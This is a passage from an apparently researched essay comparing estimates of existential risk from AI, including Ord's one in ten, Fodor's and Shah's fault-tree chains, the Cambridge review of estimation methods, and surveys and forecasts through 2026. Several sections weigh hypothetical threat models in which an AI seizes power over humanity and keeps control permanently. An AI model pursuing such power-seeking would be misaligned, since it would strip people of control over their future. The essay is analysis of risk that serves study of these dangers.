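Most of Ord's chapter is about an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future run by AI as people hand over more and more power. His one in ten estimate could cover all of these threats or only some of them, either because he thought the rest negligible or because he did not estimate them. Aird doubted that Ord thought them negligible, because Ord's table includes a danger with a chance of one in a billion.

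In the interview, Ord explained his 20% as the chance that humanity loses control of its future after creating something more intelligent than itself. That seems to include a gradual handover to AI as well as a sudden takeover, since both would end in that loss of control. A war between powers armed with AI would not have to involve anything more intelligent than humanity, so it fits more naturally under nuclear war or "other dangers" in Ord's table. Misuse is harder to place, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would keep control while the rest of humanity lost it.

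If Ord's one in ten leaves out some of these dangers, the total risk from AI is higher. If misuse and war added a separate 5%, for example, the combined risk would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four items on the list might add substantially to the risk.

"I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," Ord told Wiblin and colleagues. He thought even an AI that had gone badly wrong might keep people alive, permanently under its control, because they could be the most interesting thing it had access to. His estimate for extinction by AI must therefore be below 10%, but he did not say how far below.

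### Fodor's 0.05%

Fodor (2020) thought that Ord had greatly exaggerated the two largest risks in his table. Fodor split the risk from AI into four steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He called the last three "unlikely", by which he meant a 10% chance each. His overall estimate was 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's.

Shah replied in the comments with his own numbers for the same steps. He then said he would prefer a different chain, in which many AI systems gain power by acting together and the second and third steps are combined.

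| Step | Fodor | Shah, same steps | Shah, many AIs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI within a century | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| It is able to gain power over humanity | 10% | 5% | 10% for this step and the next |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% | – |
| It causes extinction or keeps control for good | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Result | 0.05% | 1.2% | 7.9% |

Shah's preferred result is about 160 times Fodor's. Their different views on when AGI will arrive account for only a factor of 1.6. The two middle steps together account for a factor of ten, and the last step accounts for another factor of ten.

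On the last step, Fodor argued that a superintelligent agent would not be stuck with its original goals, just as people are not stuck with those evolution gave them, so a bad start might not be permanent. Shah thought there was less than a 1% chance that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later change its mind. Shah's position is more convincing, because an AI's goals could change in many directions and few of them would lead it to hand power back. Fodor also agreed that a later change in goals would not help if everyone was already dead. Accepting Shah's 99% for this step alone raises Fodor's result from 0.05% to 0.5%.

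Fodor made a better case on the middle steps. Ord had used Hitler and Stalin as examples of individuals who acquired enormous power with merely human intelligence. Fodor replied that neither was among the great minds of his generation. He argued that they took over existing institutions through political skill and personal loyalty, and that such loyalty might be hard for a machine without a body to inspire. Shah answered that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as everyone was doing during the pandemic. He added that if some ability other than intelligence allows someone to dominate the world, we can ask whether AI will come to exceed humans at that ability. This is a good answer to the claim that AI could not gain such power, but it does not show that AI will. Shah put the probability of a single AI gaining that much power at 5%, half of Fodor's figure, because he expected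 many AI systems of similar ability to exist at once.

Fodor also objected that Ord's account of why an AI would seize power applies mainly to systems that single-mindedly maximise a reward. He argued that an AI might instead settle for what is good enough, as people often do, or might come from simulating a human brain, in which case its makers could raise it much as parents raise a child. Shah accepted the criticism of Ord's argument. He preferred another of Russell's arguments, that the stated aim of AI research is to build machines that pursue whatever objective people give them, and that fully achieving this aim would end in disaster.

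Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Shah about the danger, was not persuaded by Russell's argument either. The commenter said that nobody was going to train anything close to a perfect optimiser, and compared the argument to a warning against building bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole.

Fodor's chain also tends to produce a low total, as long fault trees do. His last three steps imply that humanity has a 99.9% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI, which he might not have been willing to say outright. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a later forum post, calls this weakness the "Multiple Stages Fallacy". The result also depends heavily on the numbers assigned to words. If "unlikely" meant 25% instead of 10%, the same chain would give 0.8%.

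Fodor said that nobody should take his figures very seriously, and that he gave them to show where and how far he disagreed with Ord. He complained that Ord had not explained his own numbers at all. This was a little unfair, since Ord had given the 50% and the 20% in the interview in March. But Ord never broke down the 20%, which Fodor tried to replace with his last three steps.

### Garfinkel and the gaps in the classic arguments

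Ben Garfinkel, Ord's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, focused his objections more on the arguments than on the arithmetic. In an online question-and-answer session, he put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1–1%, ten to a hundred times lower than Ord's figure. He said the AI estimate was the only number in Ord's table with which he meaningfully disagreed. Aird told him that 0.1–1% was the second-lowest public estimate in the database, after Fodor's.

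According to 80,000 Hours (2020), Garfinkel thought that working on AI was among the very best ways to improve the long-term future, but that people had not examined the classic arguments for the danger from AI closely enough. Those arguments had already led donors to give millions of dollars and many people to change careers.

Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, discussed the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with Garfinkel. One assumption they discussed is the "brain in a box", the idea that after years of fairly limited AI, somebody suddenly has a single system with the full range of human abilities. If many different systems improve gradually instead, Shah's argument about early warnings applies. Another assumption is that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. That may be true of all possible machines,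 but engineers do not choose among them at random, and the training that makes an AI capable also shapes what it tries to do.

One commenter on Aird's post had asked why, if the risks were as high as Ord thought, the world had not seen more disasters on a smaller scale, such as ones that kill a tenth of humanity. Another answered, much as Pamlin had in 2015, that an AI disaster may have no smaller version. Aird was not sure this was true of every kind of AI disaster. A few people had already died in accidents with driverless cars, and larger failures might come well before the largest ones.

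Garfinkel pointed out gaps in an argument for danger, but he did not conclude that AI is safe. He called his estimate of 0.1–1% "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". One participant proposed as a rule of thumb that people who accept the classic arguments should say about 10% and people who do not should say about 1%. Garfinkel found both numbers reasonable, but thought that someone fully convinced might go well above 10%. He believed that Ord's figure already came from weighing several views.

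If that is right, he and Ord may have differed mainly over how likely the arguments are to be sound. Suppose that the risk is 30% if they are sound and 0.5% if they are not. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that they are sound gets about 10%, and someone who thinks there is a one in 60 chance gets about 1%. (All these inputs are illustrative.)

Ord's book could not have closed the gaps, because its chapter on AI has to introduce the whole subject to newcomers in about fifteen pages. Readers could not easily find a more thorough account elsewhere. The commenter who disliked Russell's argument believed in the danger, but also wrote that nothing online made the case for it satisfactorily, and called this "a clear failure of the field".

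### Complaints that one in ten was too low

Other readers thought Ord was not worried enough. *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a later question on LessWrong, contrasted his figure with the much gloomier views at MIRI and asked whether the whole Future of Humanity Institute was as optimistic. One respondent knew of no consensus at the institute markedly higher or lower than Ord's figure. Another said the average answer in a survey of people working on long-term AI risk was closer to Ord's view than to MIRI's.

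As one respondent noted, the questioner also mistook Ord's figure for an estimate of extinction, so the gap between him and MIRI is wider than it looks.

A third reply was that few people would call astronomers optimists if they had found an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 2082. Calling 10% "low" made sense only in comparison with the estimates of people who thought that catastrophe was more likely than not.

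The commenter who raised the Multiple Stages Fallacy also believed that writers connected with effective altruism had a record of softening their numbers for the public. In September 2017, the same person had written, citing private correspondence with researchers, that more than 80% of specialists in the field saw a greater than 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Nobody can check that correspondence, and nothing suggests that Ord believed a higher number than the one he printed. His number was already at the top of the 1–10% range that 80,000 Hours had published in 2017.

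### One in ten or one in 100

Ord did not expect to persuade everyone of his exact figure, and he argued that he did not need to. In *The Precipice* he imagined a reader who put the risk at one in 100. He thought this reader's view was not far from his own, because a modest amount of evidence could move a person from one figure to the other and a risk of either size "would be a key global priority". He said the same to Wiblin and colleagues about a risk of 2%.

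One can check the point about evidence by converting the probabilities into odds. A chance of one in 100 means odds of 1 to 99, and one in ten means 1 to 9. To move from the first to the second, a reader needs evidence that is eleven times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. That is a fair amount, though a few surprising results could supply it. Moving from one in ten to 50% takes slightly less, a factor of nine. By this measure, Shlegeris at 50% is at least as close to Ord as a sceptic at 1% is.

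Ord's own table supports his view on priorities. If the risk from AI were one in 100, it would rank below engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories, but it would still be ten times the risk from nuclear war or climate change. If those two deserve serious attention, so does AI. Garfinkel, whose range goes up to one in 100, drew the same conclusion from his own estimate.

The exact number matters more for expensive decisions. A government might fund safety research whether the risk was 1% or 10%, but it might halt development of a very profitable technology only at the higher figure.

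The estimate also matters for the book's main thesis, as Fodor pointed out. Ord called the present age "the Precipice" because he thought humanity could not survive many centuries of such high risk. At his total of one in six per century, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 380 years. At 1%, it would have an even chance of lasting nearly 7,000, and Ord conceded in the interview that the dangerous period could then go on for a very long time. Lowering the AI estimate alone does not bring the total close to 1%. If AI is one in 100 and the rest of Ord's table is unchanged, the total is still almost 10% per century, which gives humanity an even chance of lasting roughly 700 years. Even with Fodor's tiny figures for both AI and engineered pandemics, the total is between 5% and 6%, nearly all of it from Ord's two catch-all categories, for which Fodor offered no estimates.

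## How these figures became a baseline, and how later ones compare

When *The Precipice* appeared, people interested in existential risk had already spent twelve years quoting figures from the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference. The survey's median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 was 5%. In April 2020 Michael Aird, who was building a database of estimates for the research group Convergence Analysis, bet that most readers had seen figures from that survey. Aird had changed careers and believed the figures had played a part.

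The survey was a weak basis for decisions of that size. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people took part, but Aird found in a literature review from Cambridge that there were 13. The median of 13 answers is the seventh in order of size, so replacing a few participants could have changed it.

### The Cambridge review

Between 2017 and 2020, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI. They first presented the work at a 2018 conference of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Databases of existential risk estimates*.

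*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) sorted the claims by method and rated the methods on four criteria: rigour, meaning how well a method uses the little evidence available; how well it handles uncertainty; whether a small research group could apply it; and how useful its results are for policy. The table gives the ratings for the methods that matter most for AI.

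| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Every source that Beard and colleagues found on the danger from AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. They did not think this disqualified the estimates, since other sciences use expert opinion successfully where data are scarce, but they criticized how people had collected it. Many researchers ran surveys with little concern for who took part or how uncertain the answers were, although Beard and colleagues called the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers an "honourable exception". Individuals who published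 their own estimates did worse. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of these individuals gave any sign of having had it, and many surrounded a precise number with vague language.

They also pointed out that multiplying the medians of survey answers can mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 1% and 50%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall estimates of 1%, 0.5% and 45%, with a median of 1%. Multiplying the 2016 survey's two headline figures, which gives 2.5%, has the same problem.

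For AI, they mainly recommended structured elicitation, meaning methods that help experts think before and between their answers. The best known is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Those with extreme answers have to justify them.

Beard and colleagues gave an example of how much the questioning can matter. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still thought it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health services would always stop the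 disease in time. An interviewer could question people who give "near zero" answers about AI in the same way.

Beard and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi has its own faults. Participants may conform to avoid conflict, and discussion can push a group toward the views of its most extreme members. The result also still depends on who the experts are, so a panel chosen for its worries about AI would probably still be worried after three rounds.

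Researchers have since used several structured methods to estimate the risk from AI. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation. About half were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

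The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Structured forecasting has not produced agreement, but it does ensure that both sides are estimating the probability of the same event.

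Beard and colleagues were just as critical of how researchers used estimates. They wrote that people kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed, and that a probability was not "worthy of reproduction" merely because somebody had produced it. They thought concern for reputation was partly to blame, because an author who admits uncertainty, or sets out the reasoning for others to attack, can look less credible.

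An earlier working paper by Rowe and Beard helps explain how estimates come to be used for purposes they don't suit. They distinguished between using a probability to predict an event, to rank dangers, and to give people a provisional figure so that they can get on with other work. A provisional figure needs much less accuracy than a prediction. The Global Challenges Foundation's "placeholder" range of 0–10% was plainly provisional. Rowe and Beard also noticed that policymakers and journalists tend to turn a range into a single number by taking its middle or one of its ends.

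### Aird's database

The Cambridge review came out a couple of months before Ord's book, so it did not include his figures. It also left out many informal sources, such as articles by 80,000 Hours. Aird put the Cambridge collection, Ord's table and these other estimates into one public spreadsheet that anyone could suggest additions to.

Aird was worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. The post announcing the database therefore opened with a link to a second spreadsheet, with the same questions but no answers, so that readers could write down their own figures first. Aird suspected that this was too late for many of them, since most had already seen a handful of estimates, which made it harder to form an independent one. Five people who say 10% after reading *The Precipice* provide much weaker evidence than five who reach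 10% without having heard of Ord.

The database also mixes estimates of extinction, existential catastrophe and the share of the future's value that people expect to lose, and some of these estimates are conditional. Estimates can also differ in what they assume about precautions. Beard and colleagues generally read the figures in their collection as business-as-usual estimates, whereas Ord's allow for humanity to respond to the danger. Ord puts the total risk at one in six with that response and one in three without it. CSER now advises users of the databases to check how estimates interact before combining them, and to be careful about quoting them in public because they are easy to sensationalise.

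Aird expected Ord's numbers to replace the 2008 figures as the ones everybody quoted, perhaps for another dozen years. That looks right so far. Aird's database may have helped, since it made Ord's whole table available for anyone to copy.

The researchers' 5% became the other baseline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from the 2023 repeat of Grace's survey. Before the event, the median audience member gave AI a 40–60% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad, compared with the researchers' 5%. The paper attributes the gap to the self-selected audience, a change to the wording, the use of answer ranges and the two years between the surveys. Because the surveys differ in so many ways, the 5% is a weak basis for judging whether this audience was unusually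 worried for its time.

### Details lost in quotation

When writers repeat one another's figures, they often omit the details that show what the figures refer to. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which reports on a Delphi study of AI risks from late 2025, gives the 2022 tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI as near 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about one-eighth as high.

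Specialists make such mistakes too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, rightly warns that the wording of survey questions can shift the answers by decades. But it attributes Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence to Grace's surveys. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires machines to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is a much easier test than the one in Grace's surveys, where machines must beat human workers at every task.

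A more prominent case came in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" was above 10%. CBS News used the claim as its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the claim correctly but then restated it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030", although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036.

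Hubinger's estimate is close to Ord's one in ten but much more alarming, because Ord's covers a century and includes catastrophes that people survive. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the hundred years, it would be about 1% per decade, though he doesn't assume that it is.

Shendruk mainly objects that no data support such figures and that a percentage makes a guess seem more authoritative than it is. Beard and colleagues had made a similar criticism in 2020, but they wanted people to collect and report opinions more carefully rather than stop giving numbers.

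### Earlier and later figures side by side

The table pairs the estimates covered so far with the closest later ones. Two of the later figures come from 2026 surveys, one of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and the other of a panel of AI experts whose forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Who | Earlier figure | Later figure | Difference in the question | A change of mind? |
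|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016: median 5%, mean 9% | 2022: median 5%, mean 14%. 2023: median 5%, mean 9% | None | Not in the median |
| Specialists in existential risk, on extinction by AI before 2100 | 2008: median 5% | 2022: median 4.75% | Slight | No sign of one |
| Paul Christiano | 2019: 10% of the future's expected value lost | 2023: 22% chance of an AI takeover | Lost value, then a probability | Not necessarily |
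| Buck Shlegeris | 2020: 50% chance of existential catastrophe | 2026: 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years | No deadline, then a short one | No sign of greater optimism |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014: 33–50% chance that humanity does not survive | 2020: 5–30% chance of existential catastrophe | Event, and possibly the condition | Unclear |
| Elon Musk | 2017: 90–95% chance of failing to make AI safe | 2024 onwards: 10–30% chance that AI turns out badly | A different event | Not shown |
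| Toby Ord | 2020: 10% chance of existential catastrophe | 2024: no new figure | None | Little, by his own account |
| Specialists in existential risk, on all causes before 2100 | 2008: median 19% | 2026: median 25% | Extinction, then extinction or disempowerment | Unclear |
| Experts, on AI killing about a tenth of humanity or more before 2100 | 2008: median 5% | 2026: median 2% or 10% | Later figures depend on the speed of progress | No sign of one |

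### Why the researchers' 5% stayed put

The first row is the most direct comparison because almost all the questions were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% each time.

Timelines shortened a great deal over the same period. The date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI an even chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that this last change was statistically significant among the respondents they checked.

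The 5% is a conditional estimate with no deadline, so it can stay the same when HLMI seems closer, while an unconditional estimate has to change. The rough calculation from the 2016 survey gave a 2.5% chance that HLMI arrives by 2061 and eventually turns out extremely badly. The same calculation with the 2023 answers gives a 2.5% chance with HLMI arriving by 2047. The risk implied by the surveys therefore rose over any fixed period, even though the headline figure stayed at 5%.

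The median can also miss changes in opinion, since so many people choose round numbers, and other measures did change. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and fell back to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. With 559 and 2,704 answers, that drop is too large to be due to chance. The 2023 survey invited people from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so this does not explain the drop either. Researchers seem to have become a little less worried about how HLMI would turn out in the same year that they came to expect it much sooner, but nobody asked them for their reasons.

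The median chance that survey respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

The mean answer differed more between two differently worded questions in the 2023 survey than it did from one survey to the next. In that survey, 1,321 of the respondents also gave a single probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5% again, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives their mean as 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, about seven points lower, although that question told people to assume that HLMI would exist and seems to cover at least as many disasters. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably holds down the extreme answers.

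Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum for anything more recent than the 2023 figures (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and Grace replied that the new results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" that October. The results do not seem to have been published since, so the newest published answers from this series predate several generations of AI systems.

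The second row of the table compares two small groups of specialists on nearly the same question, fourteen years apart. The 13 people at the 2008 conference gave superintelligent AI a median 5% chance of causing extinction before 2100. The 15 general experts on existential risk in the 2022 tournament gave AI 4.75%. The statistical uncertainty around the second figure runs from 1.9% to 14%, so specialists' estimates could have halved or doubled between the surveys without this comparison showing it. Still, the two surveys don't support the idea that specialists in existential risk became steadily more afraid of extinction by AI.

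### Christiano, Shlegeris and Armstrong

Christiano's 10% in 2019 was the share of the future's expected value that he thought humanity would lose by failing to align AI. In April 2023 he published a longer list of estimates, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those same ten years, from any cause.

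People who saw only the 10% and the 46% might have thought that he had become nearly five times as pessimistic. But the 46% includes wars, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments, which the earlier figure left out. The 22% is closer to what he was estimating in 2019, and the two fit together if a takeover would destroy about half the future's value:

0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, or 11%.

He may have changed his mind between 2019 and 2023, but these numbers do not show it.

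His statement in September 2026 is better evidence of a change, although it contains no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His reason, according to the fuller quotation in AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*, was that AI capabilities might accelerate rapidly. He was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation at the time, and said that the company was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The new element is how soon he thought the risk might arise, and someone can become much more alarmed on learning that powerful AI may arrive soon without changing their view of how dangerous it would be.

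Shlegeris appears at first to have become more hopeful, from 50% in 2020 to about 35% in 2026. However, the 50% was for existential catastrophe with no stated deadline, and the 35% is for an AI takeover within the next ten years. He could hold both views today if he thought that a world without a takeover by 2036 still had a 23% chance of a catastrophe later on:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.23 = 0.50.

A 35% chance within a decade is extremely high, and he may well be more worried about the near future than he was in 2020.

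Extinction can be much less likely than takeover. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who put the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% if AI takes over. Multiplying this by Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover in the next ten years gives about a 9% chance that such a takeover happens and leads to extinction. Greenblatt also expected a takeover to kill about half of the people now alive, as an average over many possible outcomes.

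Armstrong's estimate fell from 33–50% in 2014 to 5–30% in 2020. The drop may also come from a change in the question, since only the 2014 estimate clearly assumed that somebody builds AI.

### Musk's two questions

Musk appears to have changed his mind the most. In 2017 he put the chance of failing to make AI safe at 90–95%, and in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. Lists of such estimates now usually give his as 10–30%.

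A list that shows Musk's estimate falling from 95% to 20% compares answers to different questions, because we could fail to make AI safe without being destroyed by it. He could hold both opinions if he thought that between one in nine and one in three failures to make AI safe would end badly. (The lower figure is 10% divided by 95%, and the upper one is 30% divided by 90%.) He may also have become more optimistic, especially since founding his own AI company in 2023.

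### Has Ord restated the one in ten?

In a February 2024 talk, which he published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated his old figures, including the one in ten for unaligned AI. He gave no new figures and said that the originals were rounded, "usually to the nearest factor of 10", and that none had changed by that much.

Even if he rounds to the finer steps that his table suggests, where the next figure below one in ten is one in 30, any estimate from about 6% to 18% would round to one in ten. His estimate could have risen by half since 2020 without changing the printed number.

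He did say that the risk from climate change had fallen, that the risk from nuclear war had risen, and that the picture for pandemics and AI was "mixed". He gave three main reasons for his view on AI.

The first was the shift from game-playing systems to language models. In *The Precipice* he had described the threat as an agent that pursues a goal against all opposition, and a language model is not by nature an agent. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the problem is now to make them adopt human values rather than to teach them what those values are. He also thought that models trained on human text might level off near human ability. But he expected people to succeed in turning language models into powerful agents, which would bring back some of the original danger.

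The second reason was competition. By 2023 the largest companies in the world were racing one another, and Ord feared they would push their laboratories to release systems too early. The third was that governments had begun to take the danger seriously, holding an international summit in Britain and setting up safety institutes there and in the United States. He called the racing bad and the improved governance good, but did not say how much weight he gave either.

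Ord does not seem to have published a replacement figure since. His remark to Wiblin in July 2026 was about when AGI might arrive, not the size of the risk. His estimate of one in ten therefore still dates from 2019, when he finished the text of the book, though he said in 2024 that it had not changed by much.

### The safety leaders of February 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

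The question that produced the 25% covered all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, and did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% should therefore be compared with the total in Ord's table, one in six or 17%, which is well inside the middle half of the answers. Comparing it with his one in ten for AI would wrongly suggest that concern about AI had more than doubled. In the 2008 survey, the median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 19%.

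The 2026 question was also broader than the 2008 one because it included disempowerment, and respondents disagreed about what that meant. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. An increase from 19% to 25% could come entirely from the broader question.

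Respondents were also thinking about risks other than unaligned AI. On balance, they wanted the field to put slightly fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI and many more into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

Who was invited matters as much to the results as it did in 2008. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared particular views, and guessed that those present represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. The survey shows what this group believed early in 2026, but without an earlier survey of the same people, it can't show whether they had changed their minds.

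### The expert panel of mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. When it asked them about disasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026, their median probability that AI would cause a major harm event before the end of 2050 was 62%. The superforecasters on the panel gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

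A "major harm event" means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The crash of one full airliner would exceed the death threshold. The 62% therefore does not indicate how likely extinction is, or whether experts have become more worried than the machine learning researchers who said 5%.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

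Two earlier estimates are fairly comparable with these figures. In 2008, the Oxford participants gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people by 2100. A tenth of humanity is now a little over 800 million people. The Metaculus forecasts from autumn 2024 implied a 10.5% chance that AI would cause the world's population to fall by at least 10%. An overall estimate from the 2026 panel would presumably lie between 2% and 10%. Although experts in 2026 are considering machines that exist, their estimates for this sort of disaster look much like those from 2008.

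The share of the total risk that experts attribute to AI also looks similar to the share in Ord's table, where AI makes up more than half of the total. The median expert attributed two thirds of all the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow scenario.

The institute's panel is the only one of these comparisons in which the same people answer the same question more than once. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a seven and electricity is an eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These are small but real changes of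 mind about the size of AI's effects, not about whether those effects will be good or bad. If the institute repeats its questions about catastrophe with the same panel, it will be able to measure changes in how dangerous those people think AI is.
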